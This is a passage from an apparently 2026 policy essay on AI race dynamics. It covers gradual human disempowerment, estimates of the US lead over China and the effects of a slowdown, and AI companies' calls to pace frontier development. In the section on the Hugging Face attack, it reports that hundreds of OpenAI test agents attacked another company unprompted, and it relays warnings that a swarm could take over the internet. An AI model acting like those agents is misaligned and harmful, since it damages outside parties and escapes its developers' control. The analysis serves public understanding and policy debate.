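Kulveit replies that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on. Not everyone can invest in what is growing fastest, either. When Davidson wrote, most Americans had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson could answer that this favors some people over others without benefiting the AI systems, which seems right.

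Formal ownership may also give people little control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks people could become owners and rulers in the same nominal sense. One reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and beheaded him, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it. On that reading, the closest parallel is a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere.

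Votes don't depend on income, so they might protect people who have neither wages nor property, as long as governments respect election results. Governments do so partly because ignoring a result would lead to strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders. AI could weaken all of these threats and make results easier to ignore, though officials who believe in democracy may continue to respect them, and so may their successors.

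Davidson's other main argument is that AI systems that do what people want could prevent all this. Citizens could each have an AI to represent their political interests. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where competition was taking them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He thinks everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing nearly all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

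David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, disagrees. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with its owner wouldn't stop a race to the bottom. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a loyal adviser would tell each player to race. Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI does as it likes afterwards. If they negotiated, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that. AI advisers could help with such negotiations, so loyal AI might still help prevent a race, even though it isn't enough by itself.

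The outcome also depends on whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the institution, elected leaders may end up approving decisions they no longer shape, but an AI that serves the president personally could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

Davidson expects cultural markets to keep serving human demand because people will still choose what to pay for, even if AI systems produce most of what they watch and read. Those who choose badly will visibly suffer, and others will copy those who are doing well. Kulveit answers that culture shapes the tastes behind that demand, and that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money already influence billionaires' opinions. Demand can also be a poor guide to what people want, as it was for many of the students on TikTok. But AI-written culture may need less money to compete than Kulveit assumes. If 1% of the spending is enough to make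 equally engaging material, groups that defend human interests could keep an audience even if their opponents spent 99 times as much.

### Whether people would resist in time

A gradual loss of influence leaves time to respond, as Davidson points out, and he expects people to understand the problem much better once it has begun. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, people lose their jobs and influence without much of a fight, whereas historically people who felt threatened by a technology have organized, protested and changed how others used it. He thinks the largest disruption may come from people expecting very powerful AI, before it exists, much as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank once enough customers believe it. He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, and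 a society could also fight over AI in ways that leave it worse off.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that strikes, tax revolts and boycotts work only while others need the people who take part. So public understanding would help most while workers can still stop production and governments still depend on their taxes. After that, people might understand their situation but be unable to change it.

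Even then, understanding alone won't stop the firms from switching to AI. An owner in the invented town who foresees everything still loses $50,000 a year by keeping the staff. A tax of more than $300,000 on each firm's AI would make the workers cheaper again, but customers would lose their 30% price cut, and firms in the next town could undercut the town's firms. The town would do better to let the firms switch and use a smaller tax to share out the gains. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their reason to. Competition between governments could threaten even a smaller tax. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI to pay its citizens an income could fall behind others.

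### What the job data show

So far the evidence of disruption mainly concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 16% in an earlier version of the study. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

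The 19% is the gap in employment relative to the less exposed group, not a count of lost jobs. If employment of the less exposed group had grown by 5%, for example, employment of the exposed group would have fallen by about 15%. Some of the people no longer in the exposed group may have found work in other occupations.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research says that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. That is early for AI to be the cause, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release, and he suspects remote work. The New York Fed found that companies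 are less willing to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

Few companies used AI at first. Employ America, a research group, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023. It adds that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years by then. The Stanford researchers have partly accepted such criticism. According to Good Morning America, they published a follow-up in February 2026 in which they gave more weight to interest rates and said the effects of AI might have begun at any time from 2022 to 2024. The economist Jed Kolko called the studies "collectively inconclusive".

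The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, although graduates are more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This suggests that something other than AI has weakened the job market as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford result, which compares young workers with one another. A slowdown that hit them all equally would not create a gap, though one that hit software companies especially hard could. Early causes such as the spread of remote work explain the start of the gap better than its continued growth up to June 2026. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the recent widening, but nobody can say how much.

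None of these studies measured political influence. A 23-year-old who can't find a programming job can still vote, and politicians may pay more attention to young workers if enough of them are angry. Research on chatbots doesn't fill this gap either, because *Who's in Charge?* studies effects on individual users and describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and widespread.

Drago and Laine suggest a more direct test, which is to look at where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached those levels while income taxes shrank, governments would lose one of their reasons to listen to voters. Duvenaud also mentions plans for an index of how much control people are losing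 over time. It would have to distinguish tasks that people are glad to hand over from decisions they can no longer take back.

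## The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China

Many Americans oppose slowing AI development because they expect China to keep going. The strongest version of their argument is that advanced AI may give the leading country decisive military and economic power, which an authoritarian government would use to control its own people and coerce other countries. American restraint wouldn't stop Chinese developers, so it would only change which country develops advanced AI first. Someone who believes this can accept everything Harris says about the dangers of the race and still want to win it, because they think losing would be worse.

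President Trump has put the argument in its simplest form: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan makes global dominance its main goal and calls for fewer rules on developers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from other politicians. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

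Dario Amodei has the same fears but reaches a different conclusion. In 2024 he proposed that democracies form an "entente" that would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its rivals, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By September 2026 he wanted American companies to slow down, but he also urged the US government to tighten chip export controls and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. This combination makes sense in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that he said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might not slow down too.

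The argument depends on several testable claims: that a temporary lead would bring lasting power, that the American lead is small enough for a slowdown to erase it, and that Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models to learn from. Most versions also assume that China's government is pursuing the same goal as the United States.

### Whether there is a finish line

Most technologies have had no winner in this sense. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich, but every developed country ended up with all three and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country that lagged behind in stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI is like the bombers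 unless an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead gives one country fusion power and starships before its rival.

In that case, Alexander argues, winning would probably be a disaster too, because nobody would have time to check after each improvement that the AI still did what its makers wanted. He accuses many people of being inconsistent, because if AI is an ordinary technology, nobody will lose the future by delaying for safety, and if it could suddenly become all-powerful, alignment is the most urgent problem. When he wrote the essay, before GPT-5 came out, he doubted that AI could improve itself so fast, because computing power was often the limit.

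The law professors Arbel and Tokson also argue that the race has no finish line. They say a country could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They add that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors, so a leader who speeds up often speeds them up too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

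Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. AI runs on such chips, so part of the American lead in AI may be durable too. They also consider whether recursive self-improvement could make a lead permanent. They expect diminishing returns, which would let a rival catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

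Both essays treat the cases in between only briefly. A lead of several months might matter a great deal without being permanent, for example if one country could break into the other's networks before the other had learned to defend them. Alexander grants that AI might decide a badly timed war. So a lead has some value, which a government can weigh against the risks of keeping it. It is much harder to defend the claim that a country that loses the lead can never regain it.

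### How far ahead American developers are

Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks has put the gap at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Sputnik's article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the difference in overall performance at 2.7%, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes the two countries' models as close to parity. These measures may reflect the same gap, since six months of progress can add only a few points on a test where both countries' models already score near the maximum. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter,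 a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in July 2026, but it attributes this to their price, so their popularity is a poor guide to their capability.

ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, has tried to work out how a slowdown in the United States would affect the American lead over China. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models reach the public about seven months after comparable American ones. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

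The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months if China couldn't follow their work. IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that lead, which leaves roughly the gap that the tests show.

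ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can adopt methods that others have already proved, buy training data months later at a much lower price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting narrows the gap by slightly more than 6.5 months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

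Distillation certainly happens on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is much less certain how many months this saved them, because IFP had little evidence for its estimate beyond cases such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. Chinese developers may also depend less on copying than the estimate implies if they get more out of each chip than American developers do. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, since a company with more computing power can run more experiments, and American developers can copy Chinese methods too. Arbel and Tokson think o1 shifted the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate instead of following.

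### What a slowdown would do to the lead

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American developers face limits on their inputs or methods, such as a cap on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect.

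If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, as in IFP's figures, and every doubling adds the same amount, each doubling adds 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would then reduce the lead without drafting from 13 months to roughly 9.75. The actual lead would depend on how much drafting is worth after that reduction.

| Cut in American computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always saves 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always recovers half |
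|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column seems more realistic, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But the table assumes a single cut, after which both countries' computing power grows at the same rate. If the United States froze its computing power while China's kept growing, the lead without drafting would shrink by another 3.25 months each time China's computing power doubled. The effect of a ban on automated AI research is harder to estimate in months. If AI systems can speed up research enormously, a Chinese developer that used them freely might gain more than the table shows.

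In the second scenario, American developers keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and, under current practice, releases it on 1 March. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese developers would match it around 1 October. If the American developer delayed the release by another six months, to 1 September, Chinese developers might still match the model in October, or they might need until about February if the delay took away all the benefits of drafting.

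| | Current practice | Six more months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Americans finish the model | 1 January | 1 January |
| Americans release it | 1 March | 1 September |
| Chinese developers match it | 1 October | 1 October to 1 February |
| Lead counted from release | 7 months | 1 to 5 months |
| Lead counted from completion | 9 months | 9 to 13 months |

ChinaTalk expects delays in releasing models to sustain the American lead and perhaps widen it, though the lead would appear to shrink to anyone who compared only released models. It points out that delaying releases isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. Delays would give testers more time to find ways that outsiders could misuse a model, but would do less to reduce the risk of developers losing control of models they are already using.

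The benefit of a delay also depends on whether American companies stop distillation by other means. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If this lasts, a delay will deprive Chinese developers of less, but the American lead will already be larger. ChinaTalk isn't convinced it will last. Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model that writes code still has to show the user what it does at each step. Coding is also where China seems to have benefited most from American models, and where it is closest to the United States.

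If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers follow behind American ones, slowing down in the US would partly slow China too, even without an agreement. But if American developers stopped altogether, Chinese ones would eventually catch up and carry on alone. American companies would also lose some revenue by slowing down, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

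Many proposed rules would hardly slow AI companies down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander lists typical ones, which would require companies to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and test whether their models can attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He argues that these tests cost very little compared with training a model. The claim that every month counts, even if true, is a weak objection to a rule that delays a company by a few days.

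### What China's government wants

China's official AI plans have different aims from the American plan. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also finds that the two countries pursue different goals, and that China is ahead in robots and other physical uses of AI.

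A plan is weak evidence because a government can leave out its real aims. Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. That is better evidence, because a project that took up most of China's scarce chips would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence about the future, since Beijing could start such a project next year.

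Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In June 2026 a co-founder of Zhipu told Elon Musk that by the end of the year China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills led the White House to start vetting new models. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes the alarm in the American AI community when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, after months in which the United States had seemed to be extending its lead.

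So the claim that China isn't racing describes the government's plans much better than it describes what developers are doing. For an American worried about hacking, the developers matter more, because a model that can break into a power grid is just as dangerous even if Beijing never set out to build AGI. The government's aims matter because it could hold its developers back, as it has done before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies delayed models by three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Complying with those rules is still mostly about political and social content, but Sheehan thinks the same system could fairly smoothly handle models that are good at hacking.

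### Whether talk of a race helps create one

Arbel and Tokson think American leaders may be creating the race they describe. When one government spends more on AI because it believes it is in a race, the other sees this as a threat and spends more too, which seems to confirm the first government's belief. Werner (2024) described the same loop two years earlier in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. She pointed out that if Chinese leaders believed American companies' claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, they would have every reason to catch up or to stop the Americans by force.

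American companies have often gained from this argument, as Transformer's history shows. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that said a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

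Companies also use the same story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Transformer discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic.

The argument could be true even if it serves a company's interests. Chinese developers would compete for customers even if no American had ever talked about a race. Werner noted that the $47.5 billion chip industry fund China announced in May 2024 was its third round of such investment in a decade, so the effort began well before Washington became preoccupied with AGI. American export controls have probably worried the Chinese government more than any speech about a race.

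The evidence that words alone make a difference is weak. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is plausible, but it is one person's account. To the extent that talk drives the race, Harris is right that people could weaken the race by changing what they believe and say.

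### How racing could leave a country less safe

Even a country that could win an AI race might be worse off for trying. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an American sprint to AGI. The first is that the United States might lose. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an American sprint could provoke a contest the United States might otherwise have avoided.

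The second danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder for governments to assess than missiles, which can be counted, so both sides might believe they would win. If one side's AI seemed to be improving itself rapidly, the other might attack before it was too late. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of conflict. Rendall and colleagues grant that there are reasons for doubt, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

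The third is loss of control, which becomes more likely if developers and regulators relax their standards to save time. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as its rival.

The risk of war is an argument both for slowing down and for racing, because it is highest if AI gives a decisive advantage, which is also when falling behind would be most dangerous. Loss of control is a better reason for restraint because it threatens both the winner and the loser. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a shared harm like this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each government prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but each still needs some reason to trust the other.

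### Chinese reactions and the US–China dialogue

The United States and China had little trust in each other when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In a report from China's state-run Global Times, carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Chinese experts described the proposal as a way to contain their country. One of them, Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", and American politicians suspect much the same of China.

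Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a lot of regulation, but won't accept that China's progress is the problem. Amodei's proposal was bound to meet this objection because he combined it with tighter chip controls on China. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would make it safer for American developers to slow down alone, but they would also make it harder to persuade China to join in.

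The two governments have nonetheless started talking about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first discussion in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American statement uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

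US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

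Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, did report that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

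Competition continued that same week. Trump told the leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent described the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

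UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared rules of that kind could give each side some assurance that the other was taking precautions. But none of the measures the two governments have announced limits the pace of development or would let either check whether the other had slowed down.

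## The AI companies' calls in 2026 to slow down

In 2026 the heads of most of the leading American AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their work, but the companies hadn't agreed on a common limit and kept releasing new models. This suggests that wanting restraint, and knowing that competitors want it too, isn't enough to bring it about.

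### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack anybody. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. According to Inc. Russia, Altman compared the episode to science fiction and said that no earlier incident had affected him so strongly. OpenAI paused training one of the models involved while it improved the isolation of its test environment.

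Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is a guess, but the flaws have already appeared, and he says similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

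The attack is weak evidence about the effects of competition, since a monopolist could have had the same accident. But it gave every developer the same new evidence of a shared danger. If developers believe such a danger is large enough, their prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game, in which each prefers to slow down if the others do.

### The staff letter

The companies began talking about slowing down before the attack. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a pause. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports.

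In late July, 1,178 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies went further by signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its main request, that the US government support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know about the pressure inside their own companies, but less well placed to know what rivals would do without it.

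In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for one of the letter's premises, that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation. The AI Daily Brief lists reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Endorsing it required little of them, because it asked the government to develop a brake and didn't ask any company to use one.

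Altman said on a podcast that month that he found a brake hard to design because it must neither let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors nor look like collusion between them. In 2023 he had rejected a call for a six-month pause, partly because it didn't specify what should stop.

The pressure grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that drew more than 150 million views, accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman told a company meeting that week that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, but that some of those labs might not agree. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the companies had a shared set of safety standards.

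### Amodei's first essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face attack, and the other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

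He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks under a similar arrangement. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

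Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators matter most for trust between companies, because a rival has little reason to believe a promise to slow down if nobody outside the company can check it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), replied an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed ninety minutes after that. By evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed deliberate pacing. OpenAI later matched the promise to admit evaluators.

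Two days after the essay, Altman said companies should not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are under control, before large training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

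This was close to what Harris had hoped for. Four competitors had said publicly, and therefore to each other, that they would prefer a slower race. But none of them said how much slower. Berkowitz pointed out that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant, and a company can't hold a rival to a promise that hasn't been defined.

### The second essay

Amodei gave some numbers on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Part 2 appeared shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress.

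He proposed a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test models, and a regulator could block their training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

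For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could make the wait longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build the next generation with help from its old model, which it can keep using during the wait. If the new model makes research k times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next generation by w × (1 − 1/k) days. The table gives the total time to the next generation.

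| Wait before using the new model | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

If AI speeds up research modestly, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by a week. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would hold the process to nearly its old pace, which fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But if only one developer waited 90 days, it would need 93 days for a generation that a rival could finish in 12. The longer wait would put a lone developer furthest behind just when the wait was most useful, which is a good reason to require it by law.

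Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says the delay is meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He says no incident prompted it and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't finished. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the leader loses almost half of it by delaying six weeks.

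In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur lists other demands on Anthropic's staff and resources. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

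### The OpenAI memo

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The memo proposes limiting how far even a perfectly aligned superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

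Amodei wants to limit how soon a developer can use a new model for research, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable a model can become under a given set of safeguards. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but companies would have to agree on which text to use, and a model could become more dangerous through better tools or longer reasoning without any change in its perplexity. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure, even though that information is commercially sensitive.

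The memo also describes the problem of trust more directly than Amodei does. It says its authors are making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It calls for shared standards so that a careful company doesn't fall behind a careless one. But it doesn't name anyone to enforce them, whereas Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block a model.

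### What the pauses cost and who else slowed down

After July's pause, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in August. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", in the memo's words.

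The memo doesn't state how much was given up, but Brockman has given a partial measure. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack and moved the engineers to protecting its systems. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

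These were real sacrifices, but they don't show that OpenAI would slow down for the sake of a common agreement. The pauses followed trouble with its own agents, and a company whose systems have just broken into another firm has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals, such as lawsuits and the risk of another break-in. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

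Google seems not to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Musk's endorsement included no commitment, and Meta wasn't among the three rivals whose leaders endorsed Amodei's essay the day it was published.

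Releases are a poor measure of pacing, though, because they reflect training that a company did months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the second. It then paused the general release of further frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google may have slowed some training without announcing it, but its competitors can't tell, so they have to plan for the possibility that it hasn't.

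### Why voluntary restraint stalls

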